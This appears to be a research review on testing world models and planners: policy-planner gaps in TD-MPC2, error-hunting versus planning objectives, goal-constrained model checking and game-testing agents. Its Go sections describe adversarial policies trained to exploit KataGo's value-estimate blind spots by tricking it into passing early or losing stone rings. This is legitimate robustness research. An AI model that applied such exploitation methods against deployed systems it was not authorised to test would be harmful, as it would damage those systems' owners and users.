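A newer system, TD-MPC2, combines a learned policy with MPPI. According to the settings in *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), each decision takes six rounds of 512 candidates each, of which only 24 come from the policy. The rest come from a normal distribution that the planner refits to the best 64. A tester who sampled only the policy would cover less than 5% of the candidates.

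The planner also performs very differently from the policy. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, ran trained TD-MPC2 agents with the full planner and with the policy alone:

| Benchmark | Full planner | Policy alone |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control (simulated bodies) | 657 | 367 |
| HumanoidBench (a humanoid robot) | 761 | 224 |
| Meta-World (a robot arm, share solved) | 0.67 | 0.38 |

On these tasks, the planner's departures from its prior were mostly improvements. But because of them, testing the policy means testing different behaviour from the planner's.

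Lin and colleagues found that this gap can also damage training. TD-MPC2 learns a value function for its policy, but its planner collects the data. If the value function overrates an action that the policy would take but the planner wouldn't, the agent seldom tries that action, so the error stays. On four tasks, they compared the predicted value of following the policy with the reward the policy earned. The overestimate was 15% for a hopping robot with four controls and 231% for a simulated dog with 36. For a humanoid with 61 controls, it was 746% on one task and 2,159% on another.

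These errors are in the value function rather than the predicted movements, but they still matter for a check. TD-MPC2 plans only three steps ahead and uses the value function to estimate all later rewards. With its discount factor of 0.99 and steady rewards, the three planned steps account for about 3% of a plan's predicted value. Testers who compare only those steps with reality would leave the other 97% unchecked, so they need to continue the trial beyond the third step.

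Lin and colleagues added a penalty during training that keeps the policy close to the planner's past actions. This reduced the overestimates and more than doubled the average score on the humanoid tasks, though it helped only slightly on seven others. On a task called Dog Run, Spieler and Behnke found that TD-MPC2 overestimated values early in training, by less than Lin and colleagues had reported, but underestimated them by the end. They conclude that the mechanism may be more complex than a systematic overestimate.

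Other methods also bring the policy closer to the planner. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) trains the policy to imitate the planner. In *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) adjust how strongly the policy is trained to match the planner, and report that intermediate strengths work better than either extreme. Samples from such a policy should be more useful for testing because they should more closely resemble the plans the planner selects.

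They still don't replace a full run, because the deployed planner starts from the improved policy and searches further. Using agents trained by the imitation method, Spieler and Behnke compared the policy alone with a gradient-based planner that starts from the policy's proposals. On a humanoid reaching task, the policy scored 2,117 and the planner scored 4,348. When they replaced the policy's proposals with 512 draws from a bell curve and allowed more rounds to compensate, the planner's score fell to 842. On Humanoid Run it fell from 531 to 7, but on Acrobot, a much simpler task, it fell only from 596 to 554. The low scores could come from wrong predictions or because the planner never found a good movement among random ones, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

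### When cheaper samples can stand in for a full run

Testers can use a sample of the planner's proposals to estimate the average error on the plans it selects, if they know each sampled plan's importance weight. This weight is the probability that the planner selects the plan divided by the probability that it proposes it. Testers multiply each proposal's error by its weight, then average the results.

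For a planner that picks the best of N independent proposals, each proposal's weight is N × F^(N−1), where F is the share of proposals with a lower score. With ten proposals, a plan at the very top has a weight of about 10, while a median one has a weight of 0.02, so most tested proposals contribute almost nothing. By the usual measure of effective sample size, n weighted proposals are equivalent to about n(2N − 1)/N² selected plans. Testing 1,000 proposals is therefore equivalent to testing 190 selected plans for a planner that ranks ten candidates, but only 0.2 for one that ranks 10,000. This makes weighting practical only for planners that choose among a small number of candidates.

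For planners that refit, the weights are harder to calculate and usually more extreme. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization*, track a related quantity during training, the logarithm of the ratio between the search's probability of choosing an action and the learned policy's. They also prove that switching from the policy to the search changes one update of the value estimates by at most γ√(2KL) times the largest value, where KL is the divergence between the two in the state where they differ most. With γ at 0.99, a divergence of 0.02 limits the change to about 20% of the largest value, but a divergence of 0.5 limits it only to 99%, which is almost uninformative. No weighting can help if the search selects plans that the proposal distribution almost never produces.

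Testing the top-ranked plans works better than testing random proposals, because a rollout inside the model takes much less time and effort than a trial. In the first example, where one proposal in 10,000 is bad and has the best score, testers can score three batches of 10,000 proposals in the model and carry out only the top plan from each. Those three trials have a 95% chance of finding the fault, whereas random proposals would need about 30,000 trials to do as well. If the planner ranks a single round of proposals and executes the best, each of these trials is a full run of the planner. If it refits between rounds, testers have to run every round, but they can then carry out several of the last round's best plans instead of repeating the search for each trial. Those plans give some idea of what a slightly different search would have chosen, but not of the quite different plans that another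 random seed might lead to.

Testers have to match the search budget and the other settings that affect which plan the search selects: the share of candidates the planner keeps, the mix of policy samples and random ones, the weight of the prior, and the value function used at the end of each plan.

Testers can easily overlook what the planner carries over from one decision to the next. In the version of MPPI that Serra-Gomez and colleagues describe, each search starts from the previous plan, shifted by one step, whereas Couso Coddou and colleagues start every search from scratch. With three-step plans and six rounds per decision, a planner that reuses its plans can refine an action for up to 18 rounds before the robot executes it. A test that starts from scratch refines the first action for only six rounds.

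If the search budget will vary in deployment, testers should run the check at several budgets across the range, including intermediate ones, because a planner may do worst there.

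## Why do planning and error-hunting reach different errors?

A check that copies every setting of the deployed planner still finds only the errors on plans that the planner prefers, whereas error-hunting looks for wrong predictions on any plan. The two can reach different errors even with the same search method and world model, because they rank plans differently.

### The two objectives

As before, V(p) is the true value of plan p and V̂(p) is its predicted value. Write e(p) = V̂(p) − V(p) for the error, which is positive when the model overrates the plan. Then

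planning looks for the p that maximises V̂(p) = V(p) + e(p)

error-hunting looks for the p that maximises |V̂(p) − V(p)| = |e(p)|

A planner ranks plans by their estimated value, which is the true value plus the model's error, while an error-hunter ranks them only by the size of the error. For a bad plan to outrank a good one that the model rates correctly, the model must overestimate the bad plan by more than the difference between their true values. A planner therefore passes over even a huge overestimate if the plan is bad enough. An underestimate makes the planner less likely to choose a plan, but an error-hunter ranks it as high as an overestimate of the same size.

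Planning and error-hunting are most similar when all the candidate plans are about equally good. If every plan has a true value of 0, the plan with the highest predicted value is the one the model overestimates most, so searching for the best plan is also a search for overestimates. The late rounds of CEM on Wall resemble this case, because most of the remaining plans seem to end near the goal. As Tian and colleagues explain, a longer search can keep more plans that score well only because the model underestimates their cost.

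Many error-hunters measure the distance between predicted and real behaviour rather than between values. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) gives a model and the system built from it the same initial conditions and inputs, then searches over both for cases where the outputs differ. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) set a similar problem for learned world models. The search can test only a limited number of start conditions or opening actions, and the environment must accept them all as ordinary inputs. It ranks them by the gap between the predicted and the real future.

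This kind of distance can lead an error-hunter to mistakes that affect no decision, such as the wrong colour for a wall. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) compared a model's total prediction error with its error on the parts of the state that affect decisions. Total error predicted planning success poorly (rank correlation −0.25), while decision-relevant error predicted it much better (−0.84). Two models whose total errors differed by 1% succeeded 97% and 37% of the time. Measuring the error in value, as in the formula above, avoids this problem and gives the error-hunter its best chance of finding the same errors as the planner.

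A planner can compute V̂ inside the model, so 9,000 evaluations take only computing time. An error-hunter also needs V, so each of its evaluations requires a trial. Shi and colleagues allowed at most 64 inputs per search in their largest experiment. Their method chooses these inputs by fitting a statistical model to the errors measured so far, then favouring inputs where the expected error is large or very uncertain, along with small changes to the worst inputs already found. The errors an error-hunter reaches therefore depend on how well it can guess where to look. A general-purpose agent may also search less hard when asked to find errors than when it plans.

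### The two parts of a planner's loss

Vemula and colleagues' split of a planner's loss has a simpler form for single plans. Let p\* be the plan that is truly best and p̂ the one the planner picks. The loss is the difference between their true values. Adding and subtracting both predicted values gives

V(p\*) − V(p̂) = [V(p\*) − V̂(p\*)] + [V̂(p\*) − V̂(p̂)] + [V̂(p̂) − V(p̂)]

The middle bracket can't be positive, because the planner picks the plan with the highest prediction. (If the search misses that plan, the bracket can be positive, and it then measures how far the search fell short.) Dropping it leaves

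loss ≤ [V(p\*) − V̂(p\*)] + [V̂(p̂) − V(p̂)]

The loss is at most the amount by which the model underestimates the best plan plus the amount by which it overestimates the chosen one. An on-policy check carries out the chosen plan, so it measures the overestimate directly. It can't measure the underestimate, because nobody carries out the best plan or even knows which one it is.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove a version of this result for policies learned from recorded data. In their simplest case, the estimate for each action is the average of its recorded rewards. Which action is truly best doesn't depend on the recordings, so the error in that action's estimate averages zero. The policy chooses the action with the highest estimate, and that estimate tends to be too high because of the optimizer's curse, especially if it rests on few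 recordings.

An on-policy check tests the right states for finding random errors like these. But if a trained world model wrongly shows a doorway as blocked, it does so every time, so the underestimate doesn't average out.

Jin and colleagues propose subtracting from each prediction a penalty at least as large as its likely error. With high probability, the resulting policy then does at least as well as predicted, and falls short of the best policy by at most twice the total penalty along that policy's route. Such a planner would pass most on-policy checks, because its plans rarely do worse than predicted. Its remaining loss comes from undervaluing better routes, an error those checks can't detect.

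Testers can reduce this blind spot by drawing some of their trials from elsewhere. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, bound the loss relative to any other policy by

planner's shortfall inside the model + (c₁ + c₂)/2 × H × average model error on the sampled data

H is a constant that depends on the discount factor and the range of costs. The coefficient c₁ is the largest ratio, over all pairs of a state and an action, of how often the planner takes that action in that state to how often the pair appears in the data. The coefficient c₂ is the same ratio for the other policy. If all the data come from the planner's own runs, c₁ is 1, but if the other policy uses a doorway that the planner never enters, c₂ is infinite and the bound places no limit on the loss.

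If half the data instead come from the planner and half from a person steering the robot, c₁ is at most 2, and c₂ is at most twice what it would be with the person's data alone. The bound is useful again, provided the person sometimes goes through that doorway. Ross and Bagnell use this kind of half-and-half mixture to collect training data.

### Four plans

Suppose the docking robot has only four plans. Plan A goes through the doorway. Plan B clips the door frame, which the model puts in the wrong place. Plan C uses a side corridor that the model wrongly shows as blocked. Plan D takes a shortcut past a staircase, where the robot falls.

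| Plan | True value | Predicted value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: doorway | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B: door frame | 2 | 12 | +10 |
| C: side corridor | 9 | −20 | −29 |
| D: staircase | −50 | 5 | +55 |

The planner picks B and loses 8 compared with A. The bound on this loss is 10, because the model overestimates B by 10 and does not underestimate A. An on-policy check finds the error at once because it carries out B.

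An ideal error-hunter always tests the largest remaining error, so it tests D first. If engineers then correct the prediction for D, the robot's behaviour doesn't change, and it still clips the door frame on every trip. The error-hunter tests C next and reaches B only on its third test, although B is the only error that currently affects the robot.

The on-policy check has the opposite weakness. Once engineers correct the prediction for B to 2, the planner picks A, and the robot gets 10 as predicted. The check passes after two trials, but the errors in C and D are still in the model.

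Now someone locks the doorway, which rules out A. The planner compares predictions of 2, −20 and 5, and picks D. The robot falls down the stairs. If the engineers had never corrected B, the planner would have picked B and got 2. The correction made the prediction for B accurate, but it also removed the error that would have kept the planner from choosing D. A change in the building or a repair to the model can therefore lead the planner to an error it would not have reached before.

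A new check after the door was locked would have exposed the error in D, provided testers ran it before the robot set off and used a reference that didn't risk a real fall down the stairs. If they then correct D as well, the planner picks B and gets 2, as predicted, although C would have given 9. The check passes, and repeating it won't reveal the error in C as long as some other plan has a predicted value above −20.

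A planner is less likely to choose a very bad plan than a slightly bad one if the model's errors on the two are similar, because D would need an overestimate of more than 60 to beat A, whereas B needed only 8. Even so, D's score in the model was only 5 points below A's.

Planning models made of hand-written rules have a similar division. *Told You That Will Not Work* (Lin, Grastien and colleagues, 2025) calls a plan negative if it works in the model but not in reality, and positive if it works in reality but the model rules it out. B and D resemble negative plans, and C resembles a positive one. The paper's tool looks for the fewest changes to the model's actions that make every negative plan fail and every positive plan succeed. Without the positive plans, the tool could accept a repair that forbids far too much. Running a planner on a real robot can supply the negative plans, but the positive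 ones have to come from another source, such as people who know that the side corridor is open.

### The case for testing only what a planner can reach

Trials are expensive, and there may be thousands of errors like D that never affect a robot. Shrinah and Eder argue that testers should ignore such faults, like the one in their microwave oven example that no planner with the goal of heating food would reach. They study hand-written planning models and ask whether a plan can break a safety rule. They check this inside the model, without testing whether its predictions are true, so their work bears on which plans to test rather than how to find wrong predictions.

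They define a valid planning counterexample as a sequence of actions that meets three conditions:

- It breaks the safety rule.
- It reaches the goal from the given start.
- It is non-redundant, meaning that no plan made by deleting some of its actions would still reach the goal.

The third condition excludes plans with pointless extra steps whose only effect is to break the rule.

To find such plans, Shrinah and Eder use a formal model checker. Normally the property it checks would be the safety rule p. They replace it with

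p′ = ¬(F(¬p) ∧ F(g))

where g is the goal and F means "at some point". The formula states that no run both breaks the rule at some point and reaches the goal at some point, so any violation the program finds must do both. They also add a condition to every action in the model that allows it only while the goal is unmet. Every run therefore stops at the goal, and the program can't report a rule broken afterwards. If an exhaustive search finds nothing, every plan for that goal is safe according to the model.

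A planner can also hunt for errors, but with a different objective from the deployed planner's. Shrinah and Eder add breaking the safety rule to the goal and run a planner that searches exhaustively. Any plan it finds is a counterexample, and if it finds none, the model is safe for that goal.

### The diver's oxygen

Their main example is a puzzle from a planning competition. A diver has to photograph an underwater location, L1, and return to the surface. The diver can carry up to four oxygen tanks, and uses one for each swim between locations and one for each photo. The safety rule is that the diver must never be underwater, away from the entrance, without a full tank in hand or at that location. Shrinah and Eder ran four versions of the search, using a model checker called Spin and a planner called MIPS-XXL:

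| What the search must find | What it found |
|---|---|
| The diver drowns | The diver takes one tank and swims to L1 |
| The diver drowns and takes the photo | The diver takes two tanks, swims to L1 and takes the photo |
| The diver drowns, takes the photo and returns, in any order | The diver takes four tanks, completes the mission, then dives again and swims to L1 |
| The diver drowns before completing the mission | Nothing |

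They report the third version only for Spin. A planner with the full goal would return none of the sequences in the first three rows, because the first takes no photo, the second leaves the diver at L1, and the third continues after the mission is complete.

The diver example also shows how such alarms could lead engineers to restrict a model needlessly, as Shrinah and Eder fear. The shortest safe mission uses three tanks, one to swim in, one for the photo and one to swim back. Forbidding the diver to swim with only one tank, the obvious response to the first row, would therefore rule out the return trip.

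Shrinah and Eder also cite an earlier study by Smith and others, who used Spin on a model with a buffer that could hold four blocks of data. The planner's goal was to schedule five data-producing activities, and the property under test was that every plan did so. Spin reported a sequence that emptied the buffer when it was already empty, produced four blocks, and had no room for a fifth. Shrinah and Eder point out that no sound planner would return this sequence, because it misses the goal. But the property was the same as the goal, so a check limited to successful plans would have passed whatever errors the model contained.

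Experiments on error-hunting give some further support for limiting the search. Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026), in *PROWL*, found that a Minecraft policy rewarded for exposing prediction errors began thrashing the camera about when it was only weakly constrained to stay close to ordinary play. *Constraining Counterexamples in Hybrid System Falsification* (2020) warns that failures found with impossible inputs may be useless. Shi and colleagues add that a valid input can still be uncommon. But these are arguments for testing realistic behaviour, which is a looser limit than testing only plans that reach one particular goal.

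### What the limit costs

Requiring the goal doesn't always save work. Shrinah and Eder counted the states each search examined in two artificial models, each with about a million possible states. In one, a counter had to rise from low values to 14, and they placed the safety violation at each value from 1 to 31 in turn.

When the violation came before 14, the goal-constrained search examined more states than an ordinary search because it had to continue to the goal after finding the violation. When the violation came after 14, the ordinary search stopped at a violation no planner would reach, while the goal-constrained search had to examine every state it could before concluding that there was no valid counterexample.

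The other model contained no violation, and the goal was between 1 and 14 steps away. Spin examined fewer states with the goal than without it because it could stop on reaching the goal, but the difference shrank as the goal moved further away. MIPS-XXL examined more states with the goal than without it once the goal was more than three steps away, because tracking the safety rule made the model more complicated. The main benefit of the method is therefore fewer irrelevant alarms rather than faster searches.

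The guarantee covers one start and one goal. Shrinah and Eder reply that other methods also need a fixed start, and that testers can repeat the search for each goal if there are few. *D-VAL* (Shrinah, Long and Eder, 2021) describes a much broader check of whether two planning models can solve exactly the same problems for any set of objects. This check doesn't require choosing a goal, but it requires a second model, and if that model is the reference, someone has to know that it is correct.

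Shrinah and Eder also limit their method to planners that never return redundant plans, which excludes many planners. According to *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024), planners that can solve large problems efficiently often return plans with redundant actions. A CEM planner with a fixed length of 25 actions will also include unnecessary movements whenever a shorter route would reach the goal.

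The construction doesn't quite match this limit. Stopping every run at the goal rules out later violations, but a run can still include a needless detour on the way. For example, the docking robot could drive to the edge of the stairs, breaking a rule against approaching them, then turn round and dock. The search could report this plan even though it would still work without the detour. An alarm may therefore be invalid by Shrinah and Eder's definition, so testers should check each one for redundant steps. The counter experiment couldn't expose this problem, because a counter that moves one step at a time can't reach 14 without passing through the lower values.

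If the search finds no violation, however, the result is stronger than claimed. The search also covers plans with detours, so the result holds even for planners that return redundant plans, as long as they stop at the goal.

The method also covers more than an on-policy check because it considers every plan that reaches the goal in the model, not only the one the planner ranks highest. If a predicted value above 0 counts as reaching the goal, such a search would cover A, B and D, and could direct testers to the staircase before anyone locked the doorway. It would still miss C, which the model wrongly rules out.

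### The case for testing errors that are out of reach

One objection is that goals change. Wang and colleagues found that when models had the same total error, their ranking reversed from one task to another, so a model that is good enough for one goal may be the wrong choice for the next. In the diver example, only the requirement to return to the surface rules out the plan in the second row of the table. An operator who asked for a photo of L1 but forgot to mention the return would get that plan. Shrinah and Eder call such plans illegal, but a planner cannot detect that part of the goal is missing.

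Testing every goal in advance answers this objection if the list of goals is short and complete. A delivery robot in a building with 200 rooms has 39,800 combinations of start and destination. At two minutes each, physically testing every combination once would take over 1,300 hours. Searches inside the model take much less time, but they can only look for broken rules, not for false predictions. If users can also make up their own requests, nobody can list all the goals, and it becomes more worthwhile to test some errors that today's goals don't reach.

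Execution can also depart from the plan. Suppose the diver takes three tanks, swims to L1, and finds that the photo is blurred, although in the model a photo always works the first time. Retaking it uses the last tank, so the diver can't get back. This is the state that was unreachable in the goal-constrained search. Replanning doesn't help, because no safe plan starts from there. Requiring plans to be non-redundant makes the problem worse because it rules out carrying a spare tank, since the plan would still reach the goal without the step that prepares the spare.

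This objection applies less to on-policy trials in a good reference than to searches inside the model, because ordinary drift also happens during the trials. The trials may still miss rare events. If a photo fails once in 1,000 missions, 300 trials have only a 26% chance of including such a failure.

Small deviations can also matter because errors tend to cluster. After finding the start conditions with the worst predictions on Push-T, Shi and colleagues moved one coordinate at a time to the next value on their grid and measured the error again. It averaged 1.25 around the worst starts and 0.55 around random ones. A robot that passes close to a badly predicted region may therefore drift into it, and another small deviation may not take it out again. Testing states near the planner's route seems justified even if they aren't part of the plan, but drift is a weaker reason to test states far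 from any route.

The third objection is that a planner chooses by comparing plans, so an error about a plan it rejects can change what it does. In the side corridor example, the error only leads to a worse trip. The consequences are more serious if the rejected plan is the safe one. Suppose a person steps in front of the robot. Braking would work and has a true value of 0, but the model wrongly predicts a skid and rates it at −10. Swerving scrapes the wall and has a true and predicted value of −5. The robot therefore swerves and scrapes the wall, as predicted. An on-policy check finds no error, although the harm was avoidable. Testers who also look at outcomes would notice the scrape, but they would have to try braking to learn that a wrong prediction caused it.

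Shrinah and Eder's warning about needless restrictions applies less to errors of this kind. A diver who swims to L1 with a single tank would be stranded, so the model is right about the first row of the table, and "fixing" it would make the model less accurate. The prediction that the robot can pass the staircase is false, so correcting it makes the model more accurate even if no planner currently relies on it. The main reason to ignore out-of-reach errors is then the effort of finding and correcting them.

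Searching for other errors takes more trials, so it makes sense to start with the errors the planner reaches, which affect the robot now and can show up in a single run of the planner. Any leftover trials could sensibly go to plans like D, because the harm would be severe and a locked door may be enough to make the planner choose one.

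## What have experiments found when the same search method is given a different goal?

The docking robot's four plans show that planning and searching for errors can reach different errors, but they don't show how much this matters in real systems. Measuring that would require keeping the search method fixed and changing only its goal. Experiments on the board game Go, video-game testing and learned world models come close, but most also changed something else.

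### Searching for a way to beat one opponent

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves with a tree search like MuZero's, in which a neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from each position.

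In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues used nearly the same training method and search to find a way to beat one frozen copy of KataGo. Their program, the adversary, trained against frozen copies and learned only from its own moves. When its search reached the opponent's turn, it predicted the reply with KataGo's network instead of its own. The adversary started from random weights and faced early, weak versions of KataGo before the final one.

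The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, which is about as strong as a top European player. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. It won by tricking KataGo into passing its turn too early. The adversary then passed as well, which ended the game with the adversary ahead under the scoring rules. When Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

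They then repeated the training against the patched program and found a different weakness. The second adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. With 4,096 visits (roughly the number of positions it examines before each move), KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet it lost 95.7% of 1,052 games to this adversary. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

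Both adversaries play Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. Self-play had not removed either weakness, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of KataGo's many users had exploited them since its release in 2019. In self-play, both sides are strong and choose moves in the same way, so they probably rarely reach the odd positions where KataGo goes wrong.

### Errors of evaluation

KataGo's search applies the actual rules of Go, so it never mispredicts the position that follows a move. Its errors are in the network's estimate of who is winning. In the games it lost, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often lowered the estimate only one move before it lost the ring. The Go results are therefore evidence about errors in value estimates rather than in predictions of the next state. They apply more directly to planners such as TD-MPC2, which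 take most of a plan's predicted value from a learned value function.

A longer search helped KataGo because the rules of Go are exact. The extra search probably let it follow more lines of play as far as the capture. The adversary's win rate fell to 82% at a million visits and 72% at 10 million, with 50 games played at each setting. But on Wall, a longer search through a learned world model made CEM's plans worse.

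An adversary in Go also makes every second move, so it can steer KataGo into rare positions. The docking robot has no opponent, although its own planner may steer it towards the worst errors in its model. Wang and colleagues changed more than the goal. Their adversary faced a fixed opponent whose network it could query, while in self-play KataGo faced an opponent that kept improving, so it isn't clear how much of the result comes from the goal alone.

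The Go work shows how a program can be in ordinary use for years before people learn to trigger one of its errors. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the ring strategy by studying the adversary's games, and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. Others have since used the strategy to beat several other leading programs.

### What retraining achieved in Go

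From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new versions, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new adversaries against later versions of KataGo and against two defences of their own. The first defence was nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then they trained a new adversary against the updated KataGo. The second was a Go program built on a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's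 network works outwards from small patches of the board, which might have explained why it misjudges large rings.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | How the adversary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | Gift of two stones |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Ring |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Ring |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | Ring |
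| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Ring |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and from the December ring attack to its training, but another ring attack still won most of its games against the May version.

Each version in the nine-round experiment quickly learned to beat the adversary it trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, so it would have passed a test of known attacks. It then faced new variations of the ring, which look much alike to a human player. Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary that had seen none of the intermediate versions. This adversary received less than 5% as much training as the final version. It beat that version in 81% of games at 512 visits, but in only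 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence had made KataGo harder to beat when it searched enough. Progress was slow because finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

Since the transformer has the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays opponents of its own strength and style gains little by exploring.

### Video-game testers that play to win

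Game companies need testers that reach many situations, because a bug may appear only after a long, unusual series of actions. An agent that learns to win can get far into a game, but it may keep to one successful route. *Wuji* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2019) therefore trained agents to balance winning and exploring. The system found three previously unknown bugs in two commercial games, and the developers confirmed them.

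Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *GBGallery*, compared this approach with four others. They put 76 real bugs back into five games from the Chinese company NetEase. The bugs included crashes, broken rules and monsters too strong to defeat. They ran each tester for 12 hours per game and averaged the results of five runs. The comparison included DQN and A2C, two standard reinforcement learning methods, which here learn from rewards given mainly for doing well in the game. It also included a curiosity version of A2C, which receives an additional reward for reaching unfamiliar states.

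| Tester | Goal | Bugs found | Game states covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | None | 15.0% | 42.9% |
| A2C | Win | 16.6% | 41.7% |
| DQN | Win | 18.7% | 44.6% |
| A2C with curiosity | Win and explore | 22.6% | 51.6% |
| Wuji | Win and explore | 23.2% | 49.6% |

Comparing the two versions of A2C comes closest to isolating the effect of the goal, because they use the same learning method with different rewards. Adding a curiosity reward raised the average number of bugs found per run from 12.6 to 17.2, and the number rose in every game. The largest increase was in a tank battle game, where the share of bugs found rose from 16% to 31% and the share of states covered from 21% to 52%. Without curiosity, A2C found barely more bugs than random play.

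The testers also found different bugs. In a tower-defence game, two bugs appear only after the player destroys all of their own towers. For example, the screen still shows an attack strength of 10 when it should show 0. Only random play found these two bugs, because the trained agents lost reward whenever they destroyed a tower. Two other bugs involve skills that a player can use only in the last 45 seconds, and only trained agents found them.

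In an online role-playing game, random play found four bugs that every trained agent missed. The bugs occur in states where the player could already have finished the task. The trained agents collected the reward for finishing and never saw what happened to a player who carried on. The goal-constrained search for the diver puzzle also stops at the goal, but deliberately, because the planner would stop there too.

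Together, the five testers found 40 of the 76 bugs, more than twice as many as Wuji found in an average run. Part of that gain comes from pooling 25 runs per game, so it doesn't measure the benefit of mixing goals. The agents also learned by playing the real game, without planning in a world model, and the bugs were faults in the program rather than wrong predictions by the agents. The study is therefore evidence about which states a goal leads an agent to visit, but not about how often a planner exploits its model.

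People who play to finish also miss bugs. In *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025), human testers had five attempts at each task and concentrated on completing it efficiently. They finished the tasks but found fewer of the crashes. Wuji was rewarded for exploring, but it often repeated a single automatic combat action. It also tended to use an item the same way every time, even though the game offered two ways and one of them could make the game hang. In one of the two games, it reached only about 30% of the places where a crash could occur. Agents based on language models varied their actions more and found more of the bugs.

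Some later testers aim at variety more directly. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes one that trains on the paths already tested and changes its reward to favour different ones. But even a tester whose only goal is to find bugs can miss many of them. In *GBQA*, a benchmark of games with deliberately inserted bugs, the best language model tested, Claude Opus 4.6 (since overtaken by stronger models), found 48% of the bugs.

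### Searching a world model for large errors

The main experiment in *Where World Models Break*, which Shi and colleagues published in August 2026, searches for large prediction errors in LeWM on Push-T. An input x gives the starting positions of the pusher and the block and the position of the goal. A fixed policy then chooses the actions, the simulator shows what really happens, and LeWM predicts the last part of the run. Since chance affects each run, they repeat it with several random seeds ξ and define

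ℓ(x, ξ) = d(predicted future, real future)

R(x) = average of the largest 40% of the errors ℓ(x, ξ)

Here d is the squared error in the predicted final state, which a separate network decodes from LeWM's latent prediction. With eight seeds, R(x) is the average of the four largest errors. The search also penalizes starts from which the pusher hardly moves the block.

A fixed policy chooses the actions, so this search can find starting states from which the model predicts the results of ordinary behaviour badly, but not errors that appear only in plans the planner has optimised. Shi and colleagues also varied the opening actions in some of their other experiments.

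The grid of starts has five possible values for each of six coordinates, which gives 15,625 starts. Excluding those with the block too close to the pusher or the goal leaves 12,016. Each method searched this grid 64 times, with up to 64 queries per search. The table shows how often each method found a start with a risk of at least 1.60.

| Search method | After 32 queries | After 64 queries | Average highest risk after 64 |
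|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.7% | 10.9% | 1.51 |
| Gaussian process | 23.4% | 40.6% | 1.55 |
| BasinLens (Shi and colleagues' method) | 20.3% | 54.7% | 1.57 |

Random search's success rate suggests that roughly 20 of the 12,016 starts pass the threshold, so guiding the search by earlier results clearly helps to find them. The Gaussian process search uses the same statistical model as BasinLens but doesn't make small changes to the worst starts. Those changes may not have mattered much here, because BasinLens was slightly behind after 32 queries and its lead in success rate after 64 could be chance (p = 0.061). Its lead in average highest risk is less likely to be chance.

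The optimizer's curse affects error-hunting too, because the start with the largest measured error is probably one where chance made the measurement too high. Shi and colleagues therefore measured the selected starts again with 16 new seeds, using a smaller grid of 576 starts. The starts selected by BasinLens had an average error of 1.31, compared with 1.19 for the simulator's default start. Their errors were repeatable, but only about 10% larger than the default start's. The worst starts from random search averaged 1.29, almost the same as those from BasinLens.

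### When simple search did as well

Shi and colleagues also used CEM, the planner's own method, to search for errors. They adapted it to choose one start at a time, usually close to the worst 35% found so far. Among 431 Push-T starts, CEM found one of the worst 5% within 32 queries in 81% of runs. Random search did so in 83% and standard BasinLens in 80%. Two variants of BasinLens reached 96%, one by modelling how pairs of coordinates interact and the other by searching around several bad starts at once.

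A search method that is effective for planning can do no better than chance at finding errors, at least when it has 32 trials to learn from instead of 9,000 rollouts.

On a grid where only one factor varied, the plain Gaussian-process search did about as well as BasinLens (87.5% against 86.7%). In four small studies of world models for Atari games, random search or a similar statistical search did best or tied for best. On PointMaze, random search was slightly ahead after eight queries and behind after 16. Shi and colleagues suggest that BasinLens helps most when the inputs are several distinct quantities that interact, but they note that the model, the task and the error measure all differed between studies.

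### Did the errors matter to a controller?

In an appendix, Shi and colleagues tested whether these errors affect planning. They took the four starts with the highest risk on new seeds and ran two controllers from each, with eight seeds per start. Each controller drew 16 candidate action sequences from the same simple policy, executed the first 10 actions of its top-ranked sequence, and planned again. One controller ranked the sequences by LeWM's predictions and the other by their actual outcomes in the simulator. Shi and colleagues measured progress as the fraction by which the controller reduced the block's initial distance from the goal.

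With LeWM's predictions, the controller's progress averaged −0.08, so the block usually ended up further from the goal. With the simulator's predictions, progress averaged 0.45, and the controller did better in 30 of the 32 comparisons. Choosing a sequence at random gave −0.27. Wrong predictions evidently greatly reduced the controller's progress from these starts.

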